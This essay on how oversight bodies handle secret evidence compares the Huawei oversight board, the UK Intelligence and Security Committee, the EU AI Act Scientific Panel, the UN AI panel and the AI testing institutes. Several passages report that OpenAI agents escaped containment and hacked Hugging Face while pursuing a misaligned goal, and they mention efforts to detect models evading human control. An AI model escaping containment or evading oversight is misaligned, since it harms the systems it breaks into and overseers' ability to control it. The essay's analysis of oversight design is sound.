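Restricted information is a harder problem than private discussion, because even if a committee explains its reasoning well, readers can't check it against secret evidence. *Published and unpublished evidence in coverage decision-making for pharmaceuticals in Europe* describes two ways drug-appraisal bodies handle companies' confidential data. Belgium and France bind committee members, staff and outside experts to secrecy, while Germany's IQWiG, an institute that assesses treatments, publishes all its information on its website. IQWiG's approach is better for readers, but it works only if the owners of the information agree to publication, which a government would not do for a secret intelligence source.

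The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board published damaging findings about code that outsiders could not see. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened a centre in Banbury where British staff with security clearance looked for weaknesses in the equipment it sold to UK networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. After a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement in 2013, the government created the oversight board to check that the centre was independent and to report annually to the national security adviser. By 2019 the board was chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and other members from government and the telecoms operators.

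In March 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that the UK could manage the long-term risks from Huawei's equipment. It found serious defects in how Huawei wrote and maintained software, and no material progress on problems it had raised the year before. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different releases of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. This detail showed engineers that Huawei had poor control over its code without revealing specific weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

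Three features made the report easier to believe. The board's members had agreed it unanimously, including Huawei's own representatives, who had good reason to object to a false statement. The board said it had seen no need for a confidential annex, so readers knew that no secret version contradicted the public one. And the findings didn't completely suit either side. The board reported that the National Cyber Security Centre did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state, which disappointed people who wanted Huawei banned. Ministers inclined to let the company supply part of the 5G network had to defend that choice against their own experts' doubts.

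Seeking unanimity can weaken a report, because a company with a seat on the board can press for milder wording. The board also had no power to make Huawei fix its software, and its influence on policy is unclear. In January 2020 the government allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G despite the board's report. It reversed that decision in July, after American sanctions cut the company off from important chip technology.

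### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary committee that had criticised the Banbury centre, oversees the UK's intelligence agencies and can see secret material. The prime minister nominates its nine members and Parliament appoints them. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee must leave out of its reports anything that the prime minister, after consulting it, considers harmful to the agencies' work. The committee must state in the published report whether it has left anything out, and it marks the gaps with asterisks.

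These rules did not prevent the long delay to its Russia report. The committee's chair, Dominic Grieve, said the agencies had cleared the text before it went to Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019, and that prime ministers normally replied within ten days. The government said such reviews often took several weeks. Johnson cleared the report on 13 December, the day after the election.

Seven of the nine months between submission and publication passed after Johnson had approved the text. The committee ceases to exist when Parliament dissolves, and only a new committee could publish the report. Johnson did not put forward a full list of members until July 2020. The pandemic may explain part of that wait, but a deadline for clearing reports would not have shortened it.

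The report, published on 21 July, criticised the government for not having tried to find out whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. When the committee asked MI5 for evidence, MI5 first replied with six lines. The government refused to carry out a retrospective assessment, saying it had seen no evidence of successful interference. This did not address the committee's criticism that nobody had looked properly.

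This dispute was about whether an assessment existed, so readers could judge it without seeing any secrets. The committee put much of its detailed account of the threat in a classified annex, so readers couldn't judge that account. The committee's dependence on its host also extends beyond redaction to staffing. In 2025 it complained publicly that its staff still belonged to the Cabinet Office, a department whose work it partly oversees.

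### A cleared reviewer and a cleared panel

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is one person, usually a senior barrister working part-time, who has security clearance and reports in public on how terrorism laws operate. The home secretary appoints the reviewer and must lay the annual report before Parliament, though the law doesn't specify a number of days for doing so. The arrangement depends heavily on one person's reputation, but that person can't shift responsibility to a committee, and the public knows whose judgement it is trusting.

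In 2016 ministers asked the reviewer, David Anderson, whether the intelligence agencies needed the power to collect data in bulk. He and a small team with security clearance examined about 60 case studies from the agencies and asked officials whether other methods would have worked. He found a proven case for three of the four powers under review and a distinct but unproven case for the fourth, large-scale hacking of equipment. Treating the fourth power differently helped his credibility, because a reviewer who had accepted the agencies' claims would probably have approved all four.

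Liberty, a civil-liberties group, objected that his team included people who had worked in intelligence and law enforcement. Such appointments are hard to avoid because few outsiders both understand bulk surveillance and hold the necessary clearance, and many who meet both conditions used to work for the agencies. A government also decides who gets clearance, and if it can refuse without giving reasons, it can veto appointments regardless of the appointment rules in the founding law.

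Anderson's only recommendation was to create a standing group of technical experts, which the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 established as the Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises on how changing technology affects surveillance and on techniques that intrude less on privacy. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, appoints its members. They can advise without being asked, and public authorities that use these powers must give them the information they need.

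This gives the panel more distance from the agencies than the reviewer has from the Home Office. However, the public sees little of its advice. The panel reports to the commissioner, who sends an annual report to the prime minister for publication. The prime minister may exclude parts of that report after consulting the commissioner. The panel is useful to a judge who needs to understand an algorithm, but most people can assess the panel only by how much they trust that judge.

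### Remedies for secret evidence

The British cases suggest five remedies, each for a different way in which secrecy can hide something that it shouldn't.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A public version and a closed version | The body can publish conclusions and still give officials the details | A public version that misleads by what it omits |
| Visible redactions | Readers know that something is missing | Removal of embarrassing material under the name of security |
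| An arbiter other than the host | The host can't decide alone what is too sensitive | An arbiter who defers to the host, or takes years |
| Time limits on secrecy | Nobody can hide the evidence for ever | Disclosure too late to affect the decision |
| A right to state that access was refused | Readers know the inquiry was incomplete | Concealment of documents the body has never heard of |

A body that produces both secret and public versions of a report can reduce the risk of misleading readers by certifying that the conclusions match. The Huawei board went further by declaring that its report had no confidential annex. An outsider, such as a judge, could also read both versions and confirm that they agree.

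Visible redactions tell readers less than they might seem to, because a host with something to hide can shelter among the honest cases. Take the 1,000 reports from the earlier worked example, in which the body raises the alarm 260 times and 180 of those risks are serious. It gives reassurance 740 times, and 20 of those risks are serious. Suppose that 30% of all conclusions contain real secrets and have to come out, and that the host also blacks out every other alarming one. The public then sees 260 + 222 = 482 redacted conclusions, and the risk is serious in 186 of them:

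$$\frac{180+6}{260+222} \approx 39\%$$

A readable alarm would have raised the public's estimate to 69%. If only 10% of conclusions contained real secrets, a redaction would raise the estimate to 54%, so the host would gain less from hiding an alarm. Narrow legal grounds for redaction therefore release more pages and, if the host controls redaction, make each remaining gap more suspicious. If an honest arbiter removed only the real secrets, a redacted conclusion would leave the estimate at 20%, and the public would see most alarms.

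Some evidence suggests that a separate review body releases more information than the agency that holds it. In the United States, people can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel when an agency refuses to declassify a document. The panel's members come from several departments, so no agency alone decides whether to release its own secrets. In its first two decades, the panel released additional material from more than two-thirds of the documents it decided on. People probably appeal when they suspect that a refusal is weak, so the agencies' ordinary decisions may be better than this rate implies. Appeals can also take years, so the panel would be a poor model for releasing warnings about current dangers.

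Time limits need to cover both the clearance of a report and the secrecy of any passages removed from it. A law could let a report be published automatically, with the disputed passages blacked out, if the arbiter has not decided within 30 days. How long those passages should stay secret depends on what they contain. Commercial details of a product lose most of their value once competitors have overtaken it, but instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may still be dangerous in 50 years. A fixed expiry date therefore suits commercial details much better than pathogen instructions, for which periodic review would be safer.

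Disclosure can change behaviour even when it is years away, as it did at the Federal Reserve with a five-year delay. It gives officials who expect to still be in office to answer for a redaction a reason not to redact something merely because it embarrasses them. That reason is weaker for a minister who expects to leave within two years.

In 2018, the Intelligence and Security Committee used its freedom to report a refusal. It had been investigating Britain's role in the mistreatment and secret transfer of detainees after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government had refused to let it question officers who were involved at the time. The committee decided that it could not produce a credible account without their evidence, so it stopped the inquiry and published its findings with an explanation of why it had stopped. The explanation made clear to the public that the report was incomplete,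 but it did not lead to any of the officers testifying, and a year later the government declined to set up a judge-led inquiry.

A statement of this kind cannot cover papers that the committee does not know exist, as an earlier report by the same committee shows. In 2007 it found no evidence that the British agencies were complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the transfer of prisoners to places where they risked torture. In 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell, papers found in Tripoli showed that Britain's foreign intelligence service had helped to deliver two of his opponents to Libya in 2004. The committee's report had mentioned neither case, and its security clearance had made the reassurance more convincing. Parliament strengthened the committee's right to information in 2013, but a body that asks for documents by name still depends on somebody telling it what to ask for. Direct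 access to the files, or legal protection for officials who bring evidence to it, would reduce that dependence.

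## The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel

The EU's AI Act gives its Scientific Panel of outside experts a formal way to warn the AI Office about a particular AI model. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it also hosts the panel.

Article 68 of the act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to set up the panel. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which the member states had to approve. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended much of the act. It changed the fees that member states may have to pay for the experts' help, but not the panel's powers.

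### Independence from companies and from the Commission

The Commission can't abolish the panel on its own, because Parliament and the Council would first have to amend Article 68. But it has a lot of control over the membership. It selects up to 60 experts after a public call and appoints them for two years, with no stated limit on renewals. The terms all end together, so in 2028 the Commission could replace the whole panel without dismissing anybody.

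Members' positions are more secure during their terms. The Commission may end an expert's membership if the expert resigns or breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. An unwelcome opinion is not a ground for removal, so members have better protection than David Nutt had at the drugs council.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest and can veto the panel's rules of procedure, because members can adopt only rules that it has proposed and agreed to. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair after the members recommend candidates.

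Members can start an alert or another inquiry on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. This makes the power less attractive to people with full-time jobs elsewhere.

The rules on ties to companies are stricter. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The secretariat publishes each member's declaration of interests. The ban doesn't cover past jobs, so Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, can serve. It also seems to allow members whose employers have agreements with developers, such as Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who co-wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face incident. Allowing such agreements is probably a sensible compromise, since hardly anyone can test an unreleased model without some arrangement with the company that built it.

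The act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but it has no similar ban on ties to the Commission. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor and panel member, was appointed Lead Scientific Adviser, but doesn't say whom he advises. If the post is in the AI Office, one of the 60 independent experts also works for the body that hosts the panel.

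### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The standard for sending one is low, which suits a warning system. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

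The procedure has five steps:

1. One or more members draft the alert. It must give a contact point at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
2. A majority of all the members must approve it, which means 31 of 60.
3. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure interface.
4. The AI Office evaluates the alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form.
5. The AI Office then launches measures or closes the alert.

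After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the model's developer, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. It must first inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states. A rapporteur, the panel member who leads a task, then advises on the measures with two other members. The Commission can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

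An alert needs a majority of all 60 members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If 15 members miss a vote, 31 of the other 45, or 69%, must support the alert. The panel's rules of procedure could make a majority easier to reach by counting members who don't object by a deadline as agreeing, but an alert passed this way would be easier to dismiss.

The AI Office's two-week deadline is shorter than the 45 days that the US energy secretary has to answer the nuclear safety board. But the AI Office may ask for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete until the panel replies, and the two weeks start again. If the AI Office asks a question on day 13 and the panel takes ten days to answer, the decision isn't due until day 37. The regulation doesn't limit the number of such questions.

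### How the panel asks for information

The panel can't demand records from a company directly, so it has to ask the AI Office to have the Commission do so. Only a rapporteur can submit such a request, and at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs.

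The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can delay the deadline by asking for more detail, as it can with alerts. If the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and the contributors (normally two other members) may see it, for a limited time. They must first explain how they will keep it safe, and the AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

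These rules fit badly with the panel's power to start an alert without a request from the host. The Commission appoints the rapporteurs, in consultation with the chair, so members who spot a danger themselves appear unable to request a company's records unless the Commission appoints one for them.

A rapporteur must also promise to use the information only for the purpose stated in the request. If records obtained for a study of testing methods showed a serious danger, it isn't clear that the rapporteur could use them in an alert.

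### Closing an alert without reasons

When the AI Office refuses an information request, it must tell the panel why. It must decide on an alert by a deadline, but neither Article 90 nor the implementing regulation requires it to give reasons for closing one, even though alerts are more serious than information requests and need more votes.

EU legislators set a stricter requirement in the Digital Omnibus, which allows national authorities to ask the AI Office to investigate certain AI systems. Within four months, the Office must either tell them that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. A national regulator with a complaint about a chatbot can therefore be entitled to an explanation, while 31 scientists who warn about the underlying model are not. EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their legal acts, but closing an alert may not count as a legal act, since it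 arguably changes nobody's legal position.

The AI Office must report regularly to the Board on the panel's information requests and its decisions on them. It has to tell the Board about an alert only if it takes measures. It could therefore close an alert without anyone outside the panel and the Commission knowing it existed.

### What the public may see

The panel has no publication right of its own, but the secretariat must publish "without undue delay" the opinions and recommendations that the panel gives in its tasks under Article 68(3). Whether this includes alerts is arguable. Article 68(3) lists alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks, so an alert might count as an opinion. But elsewhere the regulation refers separately to Article 90 for alerts, and the publication rule doesn't mention that article. It seems more likely that the drafters intended to exclude alerts.

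Even for ordinary opinions, the exceptions to publication are wide. The secretariat may withhold an opinion if publishing it would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation doesn't define those interests, and the secretariat includes AI Office staff. An official could cite this exception to withhold an opinion that a European developer's model was unsafe, because publishing it could be commercially awkward for Europe.

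The regulation also doesn't require the secretariat to publish the rest of an opinion with the sensitive passages removed, or to announce that it has withheld one. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which handles far more sensitive secrets, has to reveal when it has left something out. Journalists can request documents under the EU's general access-to-documents law, but that law has its own exceptions for commercial interests.

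Public hearings may be a better route. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders to gather evidence for an opinion or an alert. The secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions, with no exception for strategic interests.

### Voting on evidence that three members have seen

An alert needs 31 votes, yet when it depends on a company's confidential records, normally only three members may read them. At least 28 of those voting in favour would then have to rely on their colleagues' account of the records. It is also unclear how much the three may tell the others, because the confidentiality rule forbids members to divulge confidential information but does not specify whether this includes sharing it with each other.

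The Commission has a reasonable case for restricting access. Information is harder to protect when it is shared with sixty part-time experts in many countries than with three, and a leak could help attackers or discourage companies from answering fully. The restriction covers only what the Commission obtains at the panel's request. Members can freely share published research and the results of their own tests.

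But the Commission also chooses which three members see the records. If those three told the others they had found no cause for concern, a sceptic could object that the Commission had chosen the only members who saw the evidence. Letting every member read a short summary of the evidence before voting would answer much of that objection, at a fairly small risk to security.

### The panel's first six months

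The call for applicants closed in September 2025, and the European Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Two months later, the AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, almost three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The European Commission says the meeting covered loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

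After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies for every case in which a model had breached containment. It also asked whether these cases had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Full answers would give the AI Office a count of cases at each company, like the one California's attorney general says he has for OpenAI.

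This influence was useful and came quickly for a new body, but it was informal. The questions went into the AI Office's own requests, so the regulation doesn't entitle any panel member to see the answers.

The members met in person for the first time on 23 November. They discussed the scope of their initial work on model evaluations, cyber risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office also invited them to suggest topics. The Commission's account of the meeting, published two days later, mentions no completed opinion and no qualified alert.

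The panel's 60 members have other jobs and need time to agree on a programme, so a slow start isn't evidence that anyone has suppressed anything. But the public can't tell whether the panel has sent no alerts or has sent one that the AI Office closed. Alerts follow no schedule and appear in no public register, so people have little reason to conclude much from not seeing any.

### The joint statement of 16 November

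A week before the panel's November meeting, two other Commission advisory groups, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Chief Scientific Advisors, published their views on AI. They argue in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and that safety must be an absolute precondition for developing and using AI.

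They would let low-risk uses advance faster but want stronger testing and human oversight for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also call for independent evaluations, incident reporting and learning from near misses. Their advice not to compromise existing legislation reads like a criticism of the Digital Omnibus, which had postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems a few months earlier.

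The Commission created both groups by its own decisions, so they have a weaker legal basis than the panel, which was established by statute. The ethics group can nevertheless work on its own initiative, and both groups have publicly stated their views on AI, while the panel has yet to do so.

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, whose most important job is to say when a particular model is dangerous. A statement of general principles doesn't require access to a company's records, and no developer is likely to threaten legal action over it. The statement also asks the Commission to enforce its own flagship law, which is a fairly easy recommendation for an adviser to make.

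### National quotas

The panel must include at least one national of every EU member state, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable people apply. No country may have more than three. Four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must come from these countries.

Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, criticised these quotas before the Commission had chosen anyone. He works for a member of the European Parliament but was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that member states had pressed for national seats, using their power to approve the implementing regulation as leverage. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with frontier AI. He argued that Europe had already had many expert groups full of AI generalists, and that this one needed people who had tested advanced models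 from outside the companies that develop them.

The regulation already partly addresses his objection by letting the European Commission leave a country's seat empty if nobody suitable applies or if filling it would leave gaps in expertise. The Commission says it ensured "top-tier expertise" and also considered geography and gender.

The panel's membership list gives some support to each side. The quota countries have 49 members, only one more than the minimum. Every EU member state has at least one expert, while Liechtenstein has none. Fourteen states have exactly one, but a country's only expert isn't necessarily a weak choice. Ireland's is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members nominated as chair.

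The quotas also count nationality rather than place of work. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, while the other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. The panel includes outside evaluators of the kind Zenner wanted, such as Wijk and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. However, hundreds of people applied, and nobody who hasn't seen the other applications can tell whether the quotas kept out stronger candidates.

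### The AI Office's capacity

An alert achieves little if the AI Office lacks the staff to assess it within two weeks. The joint statement urged Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, which implies that its present ability is inadequate. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* describes a related argument by the analyst Farrell, who recommends strengthening the Scientific Panel and combining British technical skill with European legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute published detailed tests of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, within six days, but it depends on companies' goodwill and lacks the AI Office's legal powers.

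The Commission has responded mainly by bringing in expertise. In March 2026, The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human control. The Digital Omnibus then added a requirement that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" for enforcement. This requirement is weak because it is subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure and sets no funding or staffing level.

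Hiring METR is a practical response to a shortage of skilled people, but it also shows how few there are. METR now works for the panel's host, has an employee on the panel, and relies on the goodwill of the companies whose models it and the panel examine. If the panel sent an alert about one of those models, the AI Office might struggle to find a capable evaluator with no connection to the panel or the company.

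## Other bodies that advise on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes its own findings and largely chooses their topics, but unlike the EU's panel, it cannot send a regulator a formal alert about a model. The British and American governments also have bodies that advise them on AI. Two of these test unreleased models, which the UN panel has no power to do.

### How the UN set up its panel

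The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 by resolution 79/325, which also set up a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The main terms, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), are:

- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them.
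- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
- Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them.
- The panel issues one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs "as it deems necessary".
- It may not deal with AI for military purposes.
- The UN provides a secretariat from existing resources, and donors may make voluntary contributions, which have to be public.

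The resolution has no clause on removing members, and it doesn't require any government to respond to the panel. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from a government or anyone else.

The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI during a review at its 82nd session, which opens in 2027. Governments could therefore end or rewrite the panel's mandate well before its members' terms expire in early 2029. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, so the members will publish it knowing that governments it may displease will soon review their mandate.

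Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such channel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had gone further, suggesting a council that could amend the annual report's wording by a two-thirds vote.

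The richer countries got most of what they wanted. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The resolution does not contain that sentence, although it makes the panel itself responsible for issuing its assessments. It also omits the panel's rules of procedure because, according to Oweke, governments could not agree on them. The panel's freedom to publish therefore depends partly on practice that has not yet been tested in a serious dispute.

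Independence also makes the panel's text easy for governments to disown, because none of them has approved it, whereas governments do approve IPCC summaries. The United States had already distanced itself from the panel when the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (Euronews, 2026). Two Americans sit on the panel, but they don't represent their government.

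### Donors, staff and members' interests

The strongest criticism of the panel's independence is about disclosure. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions. It also hadn't published individual members' declarations of interest. The resolution doesn't require their publication, whereas the EU panel's rules do.

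These declarations matter because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have found no evidence of capture. Publishing the declarations would take almost no effort and would let readers judge for themselves, so there seems to be no good reason to withhold them. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she isn't hostile to the idea.

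The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, coordinates the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Oweke writes that governments hadn't wanted the office to do this alone and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. The panel has dealt with part of the problem. It explains in its preliminary report (2026) that the three people who help edit and draft its work answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. They must still share what they produce with the rest of the secretariat, so UN officials can see drafts, though they can't approve them.

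### A report in four months and a brief in ten weeks

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The report's figures ran through May. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each assessment cycle, but it reviews its drafts far more thoroughly than the panel does.

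The report warned that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that governments may have to act before the evidence is complete. Ressa described its contents as "the minimum we all agree on". That slightly overstates the agreement, because the report's disclaimer claims only a broad consensus and says no member has to endorse every point.

If 40 people from 37 countries agree that something is dangerous, the evidence is probably good, but if their report leaves a danger out, readers can't tell whether the members thought it unlikely or couldn't agree. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel should have set out its disagreements, since documenting them is part of its stated purpose. The German Ethics Council set out its own disagreements on immunity certificates without appearing less authoritative.

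The brief on the Hugging Face incident came out even faster. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The panel published its brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended and 26 days after OpenAI and the outside investigators released their reports. The panel did not need any government's permission to take up the subject. It released the text as an "advance unedited version" in time for the General Assembly's high-level week, when world leaders were in New York.

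The brief's main finding was that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one the system's developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI added that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

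The panel could move this quickly because others had already investigated. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it has no right to a company's records. The brief drew on the work of the METR and Redwood researchers, who had seen only what OpenAI chose to show them. If OpenAI had refused them access, the panel would have had much less to assess and no way to get more.

### Reactions to the brief

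In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a company's poor security as a mystery about its model. They argued that the agents behaved as anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They would have put more weight on holding the company liable.

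A panel can influence policy without recommending any, through the case it picks and the words it uses. A reader who blames the way companies train models will want different laws from one who blames careless engineering. The panel also addressed the engineering. Its press release describes the immediate lesson as a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices, and the brief discusses civil liability and the difficulty of proving causation. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI could have been careless with agents that had learned the wrong goals in training.

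UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the brief on the day it appeared, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The same day, 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. They also indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body. Governments rarely negotiate a joint declaration in a few hours, so most of the text must have existed before the brief came out. The brief may have helped the 22 governments defend a position they already held.

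Under the resolution, the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. No government has to respond to the panel's findings, either at these meetings or afterwards.

At the July launch, Bengio and Ressa defended the ban on recommendations. When a reporter asked why the panel hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. His argument is strong at the UN, where the members' governments disagree about nearly everything in AI policy. But without an agreed standard like Britain's carbon budgets, the panel can't report that any government has broken a commitment.

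### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks and abilities of general-purpose AI. The UK government commissioned it after hosting the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, with more than 100 expert authors, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Like the UN panel, the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

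Governments can comment on the international report on advanced AI safety but can't veto it. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN can each nominate someone to an advisory panel, which sees a near-final draft. The chair and secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gives the chair the final decision if they fail. A nominee who still disagrees can have the dissent noted in the report. This seems better than line-by-line approval for a subject in which some governments have large commercial interests, because objections are recorded without removing text from the report.

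Britain has more influence than the other countries. It chose the chair, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, which coordinates the edits and advises the chair on making the report suitable for policy makers. The UK government (2025) said it would continue to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a permanent international home. The report has no basis in treaty or statute, so a future British government could withdraw that support without asking any parliament.

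The Safety Report and the UN panel's work are less independent of each other than they look. They share a chair, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for its central point that governments must decide before the evidence is complete. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between reports by different people using different evidence.

### The British and American testing institutes

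The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test models before public release, which neither group of authors can do. Neither body began with its own statute. Rishi Sunak's government announced the British institute in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Commerce Department set up its counterpart the same month inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

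Ministers have changed the mandates of both the British and American AI institutes by announcement. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced the word "safety" in the AI Safety Institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also replaced "safety" in his institute's name and gave it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The American institute now has a conflict of interest that technical skill cannot remove, because it both tests American models and defends their makers abroad.

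Both institutes need developers' consent to see unreleased models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn and winter the two institutes published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports came out after the models went on sale, so they could inform users but not public debate about whether to release the models.

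No founding law gives either institute a right to publish what it finds about a developer's model. The detailed testing agreements aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how far a company can object to a passage. In May 2024 the British institute reported on five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could learn that some leading models' safeguards were easy to defeat, but not which models they were. Its later reports have often named the model, as with its tests of Mythos. Naming models is more useful, but it depends on the institute's choice and the developers' cooperation, either of which could change.

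CAISI had more freedom when it tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download them. In September 2025 it reported that the models lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and Lutnick used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. His department would have wanted this result, but the report is still more credible than a similar one on a closed model would be, because other researchers can download the DeepSeek models and repeat many of the tests.

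The Commerce Department can also keep a model off the market. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues, who recount the episode, criticise the department for imposing and lifting the suspension at its own discretion instead of through a statutory process. A testing centre with a legal right to publish could have told the public what it knew about the danger, whether or not the evidence supported the department.

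Politicians in both countries have proposed giving the institutes a firmer legal basis. In November 2024, Kyle said the government would legislate to make the British institute an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. In the United States, a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July 2024. The bill would have established the American institute in law, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. As of late 2026, neither institute appears to have a founding statute.

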